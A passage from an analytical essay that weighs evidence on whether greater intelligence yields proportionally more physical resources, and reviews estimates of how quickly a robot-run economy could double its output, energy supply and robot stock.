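Kording and Marinescu partly anticipate the objection about robots. They suggest that if robots could do much physical work, one could rename the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" and keep the same equations. This works for their question about wages, because people would still be scarce, but less well for physical resources, because machines that can build machines expand the machine domain's physical capacity too. They also think machines are unlikely to replace all human labour, because complex robots are expensive and regulation may make them more so.

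So the objection rules out a permanent ceiling but not a temporary one. The first robots have to be built in existing factories, with ore from existing mines. A very intelligent AI would start with the same stock of machines as everyone else, and the short-run model would describe its situation fairly well while it built more.

### How to tell whether the elasticity is changing

Economists could test whether intelligence complements physical inputs or substitutes for them by tracking its share of spending. In a competitive market, the formula implies that if I grows a hundredfold while P stays fixed, intelligence's share of income would go from 50% to 1% if σ is 0.5, but to 91% if σ is 2. If thinking becomes abundant and its share of spending falls, it probably complements physical production. If its share keeps rising, σ may be above 1. This test could mislead because a few AI companies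 with little competition might charge high prices, and AI might take on work that nobody paid for before. Economists would need to compare many industries and repeat their estimates every few years.

Experiments could measure the elasticity more directly. Jones proposes varying the inputs to particular tasks and measuring the effect on the final result. He suggests starting from existing AI tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI in that 2025 study replicated 21% of the work. This gives an idea of the range of tasks AI can do, but doesn't show how much each task limits the others.

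A more useful experiment for physical resources would have several teams in a metals laboratory try to develop the same alloy with AI systems of different ability, and count how many furnace runs each team needed. If each better system halved the number, from 100 runs to 50 to 25 and so on, thinking would be replacing physical work with no sign of a limit. If the number fell from 100 to 40 and then stayed near 35, the elasticity would be low, and only more furnaces would help. If a later generation of AI then needed only 5 runs, that would show that the apparent minimum had depended on the methods available at the time.

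Faster construction alone would not be evidence of a higher elasticity. If robots halved the time it takes to build a smelter, P would grow faster, but each tonne of metal might need as much ore and equipment as before. Land, energy and waste heat limit how far physical capacity can grow, while a higher elasticity would let output grow with less of all three.

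## Has greater ability brought proportionally more so far?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one with the alloy and the furnaces. The existing evidence compares people of different ability, humans with other apes, and work done with and without AI. Most of it measures pay, patents or computer code, so connecting it to energy and matter requires a further argument.

### Ability and pay

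Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men on a reasoning test taken at conscription with their later wages. Better-paid men generally scored higher, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly one man in six exceeds. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

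This does not establish diminishing returns, because Keuschnigg and his co-authors calculated how well men at each wage had scored, whereas the return to ability is how much men with each score earn. Luck can make the two very different. Suppose that ability and earnings both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.4, and that extra ability keeps raising a man's expected position on the earnings curve by the same amount, without limit. The top 1% of earners would still average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, because most people who reach the very top have also been lucky.

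A modest average ability among top earners is therefore not evidence of a ceiling. It is harder to explain why the average stays flat, since on these assumptions it would rise from 0.5 standard deviations at the 90th percentile of earnings to 0.75 at the 97th. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested luck and social background as reasons, and noted that the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

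The plateau doesn't appear in Finland, which gave its conscripts a similar test. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found that average ability rises faster near the top of the earnings scale. Finns at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged around the 60th percentile on the test, those at the 90th averaged around the 68th, and the top 1% averaged around the 80th. When Terviö instead ranked men by ability, their earnings rank rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster after that.

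Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later found the same shape among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. His earnings figures include business income as well as wages, which might partly explain the difference.

Even the Finnish curve covers a narrow range of minds. All the men had brains of the same basic design, and the nine-point scale that both armies used puts roughly the top 4% in a single band, so a man who is one in 25 gets the same mark as a man who is one in a million. Whether a curve stays steep or flattens within that range, we can infer little from it about minds well beyond the range.

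Pay is also a poor measure of resources. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that pay in Swedish finance surged although its workers became no more talented. A trader's bonus may simply be money that someone else lost, while an engineer on an ordinary salary may find a catalyst that saves fuel in chemical plants worldwide.

Inventions bear more directly on physical resources. Terviö cites research on Finnish patents in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. So within the human range, people with greater ability are much more likely to invent something. But a count of inventors doesn't measure how much energy or material their inventions saved, and the high scorers may also have gone to better schools.

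### Research effort and chip density

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers in various industries with the progress they made, so it shows the effect of adding more minds rather than better ones. In its best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By the paper's account, growth across the economy continued because rising research effort made up for falling research productivity.

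Productivity here means percentage growth per researcher. If 18 times as many researchers produce the same percentage growth, productivity has halved about four times, or roughly once a decade. By this measure, returns have diminished steeply.

Chip density doubled every two years for 42 years, which makes 21 doublings, or a two-millionfold increase. If research effort grew at a steady rate, the total amount of research ever done on chips rose about 18 times over the same period, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of total research therefore came with about five doublings of density, or a 32-fold increase, even though each additional researcher added less percentage growth than before. In the formula R = k·I^a, with total research as I and density as R, a is about 5.

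Chips are an unusually favourable case, because the first transistors were far larger than atoms, so engineers had a lot of room to shrink them. Most equipment that handles energy and matter started much closer to its limits. Heat engines, for example, have improved by only seven doublings.

It is also unclear how well a count of researchers measures ability. Productivity might fall because the remaining problems are harder, because large teams duplicate each other's work, or because a field that grows 18-fold has to recruit less talented people. A better mind would help with the last two causes and might help with the first. The number of ordinary researchers a problem requires is therefore a weak guide to how much a superhuman researcher would achieve.

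### Apes and ice-age people

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres, and a human's about 1,350. Chimpanzees survive in a few African forests, while people run mines and power stations on every inhabited continent. A brain about three times the size seems to have brought far more than three times the resources.

Yudkowsky draws a related conclusion from fossils in his report on the microeconomics of an intelligence explosion. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection favours a bigger brain only if the extra tissue improves an animal's chances of leaving descendants more than the need for extra food reduces them. The brains of our ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years, but they would soon have stopped growing if each additional cubic centimetre had been much less useful than the one before. Yudkowsky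 infers that the marginal return on brain size did not fall and probably rose, perhaps because better-organised brains made more use of each addition.

Almost everything else changed too over those three million years. Our ancestors acquired stone tools, cooking and language, all of which made a large brain more useful or easier to feed. The fossils are equally consistent with brains and tools making each other more useful and with returns to brains alone continuing to rise. Yudkowsky also measures the return in descendants. An ape that outwits a rival for a mate has more offspring, but its group has no more food. Such competition could have enlarged brains for a very long time without increasing the species' resources.

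The rough numbers in the table help separate the effect of brains from the effect of what people built with them. The populations are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The power figures include energy from food and fuel.

| Population | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Number | Power used (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees around 1900 | 400 | 1 million | 0.1 |
| People 20,000 years ago | at least 1,350 | 3 million | 1 |
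| People today | 1,350 | 8 billion | 18,000 |

Brain volume slightly more than tripled from chimpanzees to ice-age hunters, while power rose about tenfold, which is more than proportional but not dramatically so. The next 18,000-fold increase in power came from farming, writing, metals, engines and a larger population, with no increase in brain size.

The brain still matters, because there is no sign that chimpanzees would ever have done the same, however long they had. People can copy each other's skills accurately enough for knowledge to build up from one generation to the next. If that ability appeared once brains passed some threshold, the return to intelligence at that point was enormous, but it took thousands of years to arrive. Greater intelligence beyond the threshold might then only speed up a process that ordinary people can already sustain. Alternatively, there may be further thresholds.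 One candidate is the ability of software to copy a learned skill exactly and in seconds, whereas every human engineer has to learn from scratch.

### Code written and code shipped

The data from AI are much better than the data from fossils. They are mostly about software, where almost every step of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with an equally active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools came in three generations: software that completes a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task alone.

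The table shows how much output rose for developers who had adopted all three.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and his co-authors attribute the decline to human bottlenecks, because someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, lower than any of the values Kording and Marinescu tried.

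The return didn't shrink from one generation of tools to the next, though. Autocompletion multiplied lines of code by 3.3 and releases by 1.10, while agents that work alongside the programmer multiplied lines by 8.4 and releases by 1.20. In both cases, each doubling of code came with about 6% more releases, which is a very low return. Lines of code are a loose measure of ability, however, since a tool can write more lines than a task needs.

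Total use of new apps in their first three months also did not rise in four large app stores, including Apple's and Google's, even though developers published more apps in most of them. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users. These apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. In either case, the final limit was customers' attention, which better programming can't increase.

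*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed each month, with unlimited use of AI tools. In records from 802 developers, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. This increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. Comparing developers with others at the company in the same months, the paper attributed an increase of about 46% to AI. Two stricter methods put it at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

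Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, a factor of about 20, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Each doubling of the bill came with about 13% more pull requests. The spending may still have been worthwhile. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds less than 6% to that, and the extra output was probably worth more.

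Reviewing the code became the bottleneck, as in the GitHub data, but the company got around it by giving more of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers undid changes no more often than before, though He and colleagues warn that this measure would miss many kinds of defect. A low elasticity may therefore describe only the period before AI takes over the next stage. The gain was about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12%, possibly nothing, in older ones. Gains may also be smaller in physical industry, since most of the world's mines, grids and smelters are old.

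Neither study isolates the value of an extra unit of capability. Developers were learning to use the models more while better ones were coming out, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they repeated their analysis as if a new model had come out in August 2025, a month without a release, they found a jump as large as those for the real releases. The company's records measure the return on using AI rather than on greater capability. Software is also an easy case because producing it requires no raw materials or industrial equipment.

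### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI's knowledge helps people do hands-on work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA, with no instructions beyond the goal.

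Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI cut the chance of finishing to a quarter of what it was without AI, or raised it to 2.6 times that level.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

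Language models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on such biology problems as novices with only the internet. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's model o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The participants and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the advantage seems to have disappeared in laboratory work.

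Some of the loss was due to the models, which often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. More capable models could fix that. Some was due to a lack of manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model. Nobody seems to have published a trial of similar size with the far stronger models of 2026, or one with experienced technicians, who would know better what to ask and could carry out the instructions.

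### Robot laboratories

If poor manual skill is the obstacle, a laboratory can use robots instead. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and had it search for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40%, setting a record after three rounds. R&D World reports that the project took six months and that the final cost was $422 a gram.

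A 40% lower cost means about 1.7 times as much protein for the same money. This is a physical gain from an AI's decisions, larger than most of the gains in the software studies. But robots that can test 36,000 mixtures would help any experimenter, so the result doesn't isolate the model's contribution. It also doesn't suggest that thinking replaced much of the testing.

A project by Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one shows more clearly where the time goes. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and Molecule.one's system had to propose a useful new reaction and make it work. They had an idea and a detailed plan within three days, and the whole project took a month. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, adds that the AI laid out the first 384 experiments in half an hour, but setting up the robots, running the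 experiments and analysing the results took another eight days.

That first round failed because two ingredients in nearly all of the 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. The chemists found the problem, and the AI replaced one of the ingredients. In the next round 37 of 96 attempts worked, and in the last round six of seven did.

Thinking infinitely fast would have saved this project about three days out of thirty. A chemist or an AI that thought better could have saved most of the first round by noticing the clash in advance, instead of needing 384 experiments to find it. It is uncertain how often a better mind could have known the answer in advance, since many such clashes may not be in any textbook.

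Other automated laboratories have also struggled to keep up. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that one ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a material glow more brightly, but that algorithms still suggest new materials faster than laboratories can test them. Early claims also need checking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the researchers behind A-Lab, a well-known robotic materials laboratory, corrected their statements about how many of its materials were new and which ones it had actually made.

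### Revenue and electricity

An AI that people pay for can bring in physical resources without improving any factory, because its owners can spend the money on chips and power stations. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, observed in August 2026 that AI revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. That corresponds to about 17% more revenue per point. Returns on this scale are increasing, because each point adds more revenue than the one before.

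Part of that depends on the choice of scale, as with any measure of capability. A bigger problem is that the index and the revenue both rose year after year, and any two things that grow steadily will show a neat ratio of this kind. Over the same years, AI companies also built better products and hired salespeople, and their customers got used to the tools. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of the estimated gain came with accumulated use, and only a small part came when a developer first adopted AI. Revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving.

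Revenue can also grow faster than the benefit to customers. That company's spending on its main AI tool grew 20-fold while its output less than doubled. This looks like a huge return to capability for the supplier, but the customer is partly betting that its engineers will learn to use the tool better. A cleaner test would compare the earnings of better and weaker models released in the same month, at the same price and with the same sales effort. Even then, much of the difference might be business taken from the weaker model, which would add nothing to the total.

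AI's use of physical resources has grown more slowly. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 50 gigawatts, or about 0.3% of all the power that people use from all sources. AI accounted for only part of this. Data centres' electricity use has recently grown by 15% a year, a rate that doubles it every five years. AI's part has grown faster, but still far more slowly than effective computing power, which Genewein and colleagues estimate has grown tenfold a year. Much of that increase came from better chips and algorithms and needed no additional electricity.

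Developers need electricity to train a better model in the first place, so some of this electricity is a cause of greater capability rather than a result of it. If a company doubles its electricity supply and then produces a better model, the doubling is not evidence that better models bring in more electricity.

Investors' expectations also make it harder to tell how many resources a company's existing ability has brought in, because companies build data centres years before customers pay for them. An AI company might earn $10 billion a year, spend $6 billion on running its existing models and put $20 billion into new data centres. Its customers would have paid for $4 billion of the construction. Investors and lenders would have paid for the other $16 billion because they expect future models to earn much more. On this accounting, a fifth of the new capacity is a return to the company's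 existing ability, and the rest depends on expectations of ability that it may never achieve. The division is less clear for the largest technology companies, which can also pay for data centres with profits from advertising and online shopping.

A system that merely seems likely to become very capable can still attract physical resources, but only while people believe in it. In the 1840s, British investors put huge sums into railways that mostly earned far less than they had hoped. Many lost their money, but the tracks stayed and trains ran on them for generations. If investors lost faith in AI, construction would slow sharply, but whoever owned the finished data centres would keep them.

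Spending ten times as much also doesn't buy ten times the electricity if the equipment is scarce. A company has to wait for a factory to make a gas turbine or a large transformer. If many companies want them at once, the price rises first, and supply grows only as fast as manufacturers can expand.

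## How fast could automated industry multiply itself?

The firms that make turbines and transformers can expand only as fast as they find machines, materials and workers. Other factories can supply the machines and materials, but not the workers. A country that doubled its stock of machine tools tomorrow would have nobody to run half of them. If AI could direct robots well enough to replace people, industry could also manufacture its workforce, with robots building the factories that make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages this growth might go through. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally machines that build on the scale of atoms replace the robots.

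### From human hands to nanotechnology

AI could raise physical output even before robots are available. A warehouse worker could wear a phone whose camera lets an AI watch the work and suggest the next step, and the same AI could plan the whole firm's work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make typical workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, by bringing both closer to today's best. Output would double again if office workers took manual jobs once AI did their old ones. These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten times today's physical output.

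The factor of three for firms looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes a much smaller gain in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of calculations about automated economies. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps. Workers also need equipment. By Binder's figures, running every American plant every hour of the week would only slightly more than double the rate at which existing machines could reproduce themselves, so even a tenfold increase in output would require many new factories.

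Once robots can do all the physical work, the speed of growth depends on how long they take to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, which add about half as much value each year as their plant and equipment is worth. Reinvesting all of that value would double the stock of plant and equipment in about two years, and better management might halve that time. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. But large numbers of new robots need new factories, which take a year or two to build, and allowing for this raises the second estimate to about a year. Elsewhere in the same note, Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of a few years instead. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

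The nanotechnology stage is the most speculative. Small machines can work faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume for taking in material. Small organisms also reproduce faster. Populations of bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that tiny self-copying machines might double in days or weeks.

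### Machines that make machines

Binder uses input-output tables to calculate how fast robot factories could multiply. In these tables, the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. An imaginary economy with two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such tables.

Suppose one kind of machine does all the work. In a steelworks it makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and in a workshop it makes two new machines a year, each containing 5 tonnes of steel. Each new machine therefore takes one machine-year of work, half in the steelworks and half in the workshop. If the machines are split equally between the two and new ones start work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 1 per year and doubles every 0.69 years (the natural logarithm of 2), or about eight months. If a tenth of the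 machines wear out each year, the rate falls to 0.9 and the doubling time rises to about nine months.

With human operators, this economy could hardly grow, because no one would be available to run the extra machines. Automation removes that limit without any new invention. Improving a single industry would help less. If a better design halved the steel in each machine, a new machine would take three quarters of a machine-year, and growth would be a third faster. Even a machine that contained no steel would only double the growth rate, because the workshop would still need half a machine-year to make it.

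Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. If x is the list of their outputs and g the growth rate, then

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x.

A describes what the industries use up in production, D what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and K the equipment they hold for each unit of yearly output. On this path, industries reinvest all their output and people consume nothing. The growth rate that solves the equation with a positive output for every industry is the fastest the economy can sustain, a result that goes back to John von Neumann. Growing that fast would require a very different mix of industries from today's, with construction making up about 20% of output instead of 5%, and machinery 17% instead of 1%.

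### Doubling in about a year

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain, which would let one server replace over a hundred workers. However, the plausible range for the number of operations needed spans a factor of ten thousand.

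The table gives doubling times in months, calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Today's working hours | Wartime schedules | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Poorer ores and dearer fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
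| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two schedules. It would double in nine months to 1.2 years if it reinvested everything, and in 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consumed as much as a standard model of saving predicts. The result doesn't depend much on American data. With free labour, tables for 16 rich countries give doubling times from about 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

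Some of the assumptions are generous. In Binder's own calculation, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate on wartime schedules from 0.79 a year to 0.46, before he allows for delays or consumption, although his article for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), claims that such a rise would barely affect growth. More expensive fuel lowers the rate only to 0.70, but replacing fossil fuels entirely lowers it to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't enough, and Binder agreed. As he acknowledges in the article, an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would probably take closer to two years than one to double.

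Delays become more costly as growth speeds up. If new machines in the two-industry economy took L years to install, the growth rate would satisfy

g = a·e^(−gL),

where a is the rate without any delay. With a = 1 and a delay of one year, growth falls to 0.57. Machines ten times as productive would raise it only to about 1.75, and machines a hundred times as productive to about 3.4. Better machines bring steeply diminishing returns unless someone also shortens the delay. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

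### The first few years

Today's economy would start with the wrong mix of industries. If only 10 of the 100 machines in the two-industry economy were in the workshop, they would make just 20 new machines in the first year, even with plenty of spare steel. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the American economy could change its mix while consumption stayed at its present level. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months because so little of the economy makes them now. Electricity takes longer because the sector is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. If the economy invests half its output and new plant takes half a year to come into use, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because much of that stock is housing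 and much of the rest makes things that people need.

Factories without people would need no offices, payroll systems or driver's cabs. They could also use cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a far larger economy. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that such changes could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, before accounting for consumption. The estimate assumes that builders never wait for a permit and always match the fastest construction times achieved so far.

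Binder also finds that the fastest possible growth rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades engineers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed to produce each tonne of steel. Nobody was trying to make industry copy itself faster, so a more capable designer with that aim might make large gains quickly, some of them by going back to old methods.

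### Energy payback

The time an energy system takes to repay the energy used to build it limits how fast it can multiply. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' output goes into making new panels, their number grows by at most a tenth a day and takes at least seven days to double.

Today's solar farms are much slower. In an automated American economy that ran on them, the power sector would have a payback time of about 1.6 years and could not double in less than 13 months. The companion analysis to Binder's that compared 123 materials with their thermodynamic floors also considers a solar power system designed to multiply quickly. The system combines the thin plastic panels described earlier with iron-air batteries and aluminium power lines. Most of these parts need to last only a year. The table gives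 the results in days.

| Design | Payback with today's processes | Payback at the thermodynamic floor | Fastest doubling, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 4.3 | 23 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 3.4 | 16 |

The factories that make the parts account for much of the gap between payback time and doubling time. In a slow economy, the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of output. If the economy doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old, so that energy is spread over much less output. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it, and a factory for silicon switches has to run for 151 days.

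Let T be the payback time of the grid alone. Each process in making the grid contributes some part of T, and S is the sum of these parts, each multiplied by the time that the process's factory needs to match its own energy cost. The growth rate then satisfies

g·T + g²·S = 1.

For the last design in the table, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. This gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

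Better design could therefore make the energy sector multiply roughly 20 times as fast, even when power has to travel 1,000 km. Making every material with the least energy physically possible would shorten the energy payback time by only another factor of three, and solar panels installed at sunset would still generate no power until morning.

Much of the gain comes from designing for fast growth rather than from cleverness, since today's panels are designed for customers who want them to last 25 years. The design still needs inventions. Nobody mass-produces the solar cells it relies on, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Anthropic's Claude models helped to design the system and estimated how long each factory would take to build, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.

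Two to three weeks is a limit for one sector, not a forecast for the economy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and any of them could grow more slowly. In the same analysis, an automated economy that runs on fossil fuels doubles in about seven months. Free energy would shorten that only to about five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

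### Learning from each robot

Products also become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain practice, a pattern called an experience curve. Typically, the cost halves after a fixed number of doublings in total production. According to figures collected by Davidson and Hadshar, this takes between one and ten doublings in the chemical industry and about three for the economy as a whole. For computer chips, it takes only 0.2 doublings if we count research effort instead of production. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots will need between one and five.

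If robots cost half as much to make, their number can double in half the time. Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three together take a year and a half, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. Physical limits would break this pattern. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that robots could multiply about a billionfold before running short of sunlight. In their most aggressive case, the robots would by then double in less than a second, which is absurd.

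In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that a superintelligence would have a steeper experience curve because it would need fewer experiments. Davidson suggested that it might learn ten times as much from each robot, which would shift the curve once without changing its slope. If people needed 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, a superintelligence would need 10 billion. On a curve where costs halve every three doublings, growth would be about 2.2 times as fast at every stage, and the six years would shrink to about three.

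On that curve, the growth rate rises as the cube root of learning, so learning a thousand times as much from each robot makes growth only ten times as fast. On the curve for chips, the growth rate would rise as the fifth power of learning. Whether returns to better learning diminish therefore depends largely on the curve's slope, which varies greatly between industries.

The reader replied that engineers who know physics can build a rope bridge that works the first time, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that human progress might level off where a superintelligence could continue, and that AI might find better methods of learning, as people did with the scientific method. Existing data can't settle the question, because all the measured curves describe human engineers.

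### Doubts about nanotechnology

Shrinking ordinary machines might give them some of the speed of small organisms without any new science. An engineer who commented on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is five times smaller. He calculated that a miniature machine economy could double in about five weeks, then build full-sized goods once it had grown large enough. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way.

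The comparison with organisms is weaker for nanotechnology proper, because self-copying machines would have to make the machines that make smelters and ships, whereas a fruit fly makes only more fruit flies. Davidson and Hadshar called their figure of days or weeks an upper bound on speed, but Davidson conceded in the comments that the true limit could be faster or slower.

Another reader of their note proposed growing swarms of AI-designed insects that would merge into large working animals. If a thousand one-milligram insects doubled every two days, they would weigh a billion tonnes after a hundred days. Critics answered that designing such a creature would require a far better understanding of biology than anyone has, and might be impossible. Davidson added that larger and more sophisticated animals consistently take longer to reproduce.

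Nanotechnology would also need energy. Tiny machines that sent power across a country would face the same limits on batteries and cables as any other machines. According to the companion analysis, they would therefore probably take weeks to double their energy supply, but a doubling time of several days can't be ruled out if the machines instead used sunlight where it fell.

### Robots in 2026

All these doubling times assume that robots can do any physical job, which they can't yet. In August 2026, Binder reported that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models could control robot arms and fly drones. Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hoped to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. But full-sized humanoids still cost more than $100,000, because manufacturers built few of them and did much of the engineering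 by hand. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids built by 2025, most of them companions or toys rather than industrial workers.

Binder's model has over 20 million robots about four years after full automation begins. To check whether this is plausible, he cites the research group Epoch AI, which thought manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

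Binder argues that the machines are already good enough and that only the intelligence to control them is missing. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. He expects any AI that can do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, to be able to control such machines too. The history of remote control is good evidence that the hardware is capable, but weaker evidence that AI could control it, because every human operator has a lifetime of experience using their hands. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, language models with extensive knowledge of biology gave novices only modest help with practical work.

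### Chips, know-how and regulation

Some parts of industry may not expand as easily as their prices suggest. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity early can make up for long delivery times. He added that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his broad categories might hide a bottleneck. But if nothing can replace an input, a shortage could do serious harm even if the input is a small share of spending. Another reader suggested that factories could expand production of less advanced chips much more easily, which would help if robots can run on them.

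Input-output tables also leave out unwritten know-how, such as the tricks Zeiss's workers use to make mirrors. AI would have to learn those tricks before an automated economy could copy Zeiss's factory. AI that directs human workers might collect much of this knowledge before robots replace them.

Growth could slow if people still have to do some tasks. Binder replies that if they still did one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people could move to that task from the other nineteen. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which would take several years. But retraining a baker to polish mirrors for Zeiss might also take years, so a shortage of specialists could slow growth much sooner.

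Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Competition between countries has not stopped governments from holding back nuclear power for decades, but nuclear power was never expected to double a country's industry every year or two. A contributor who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

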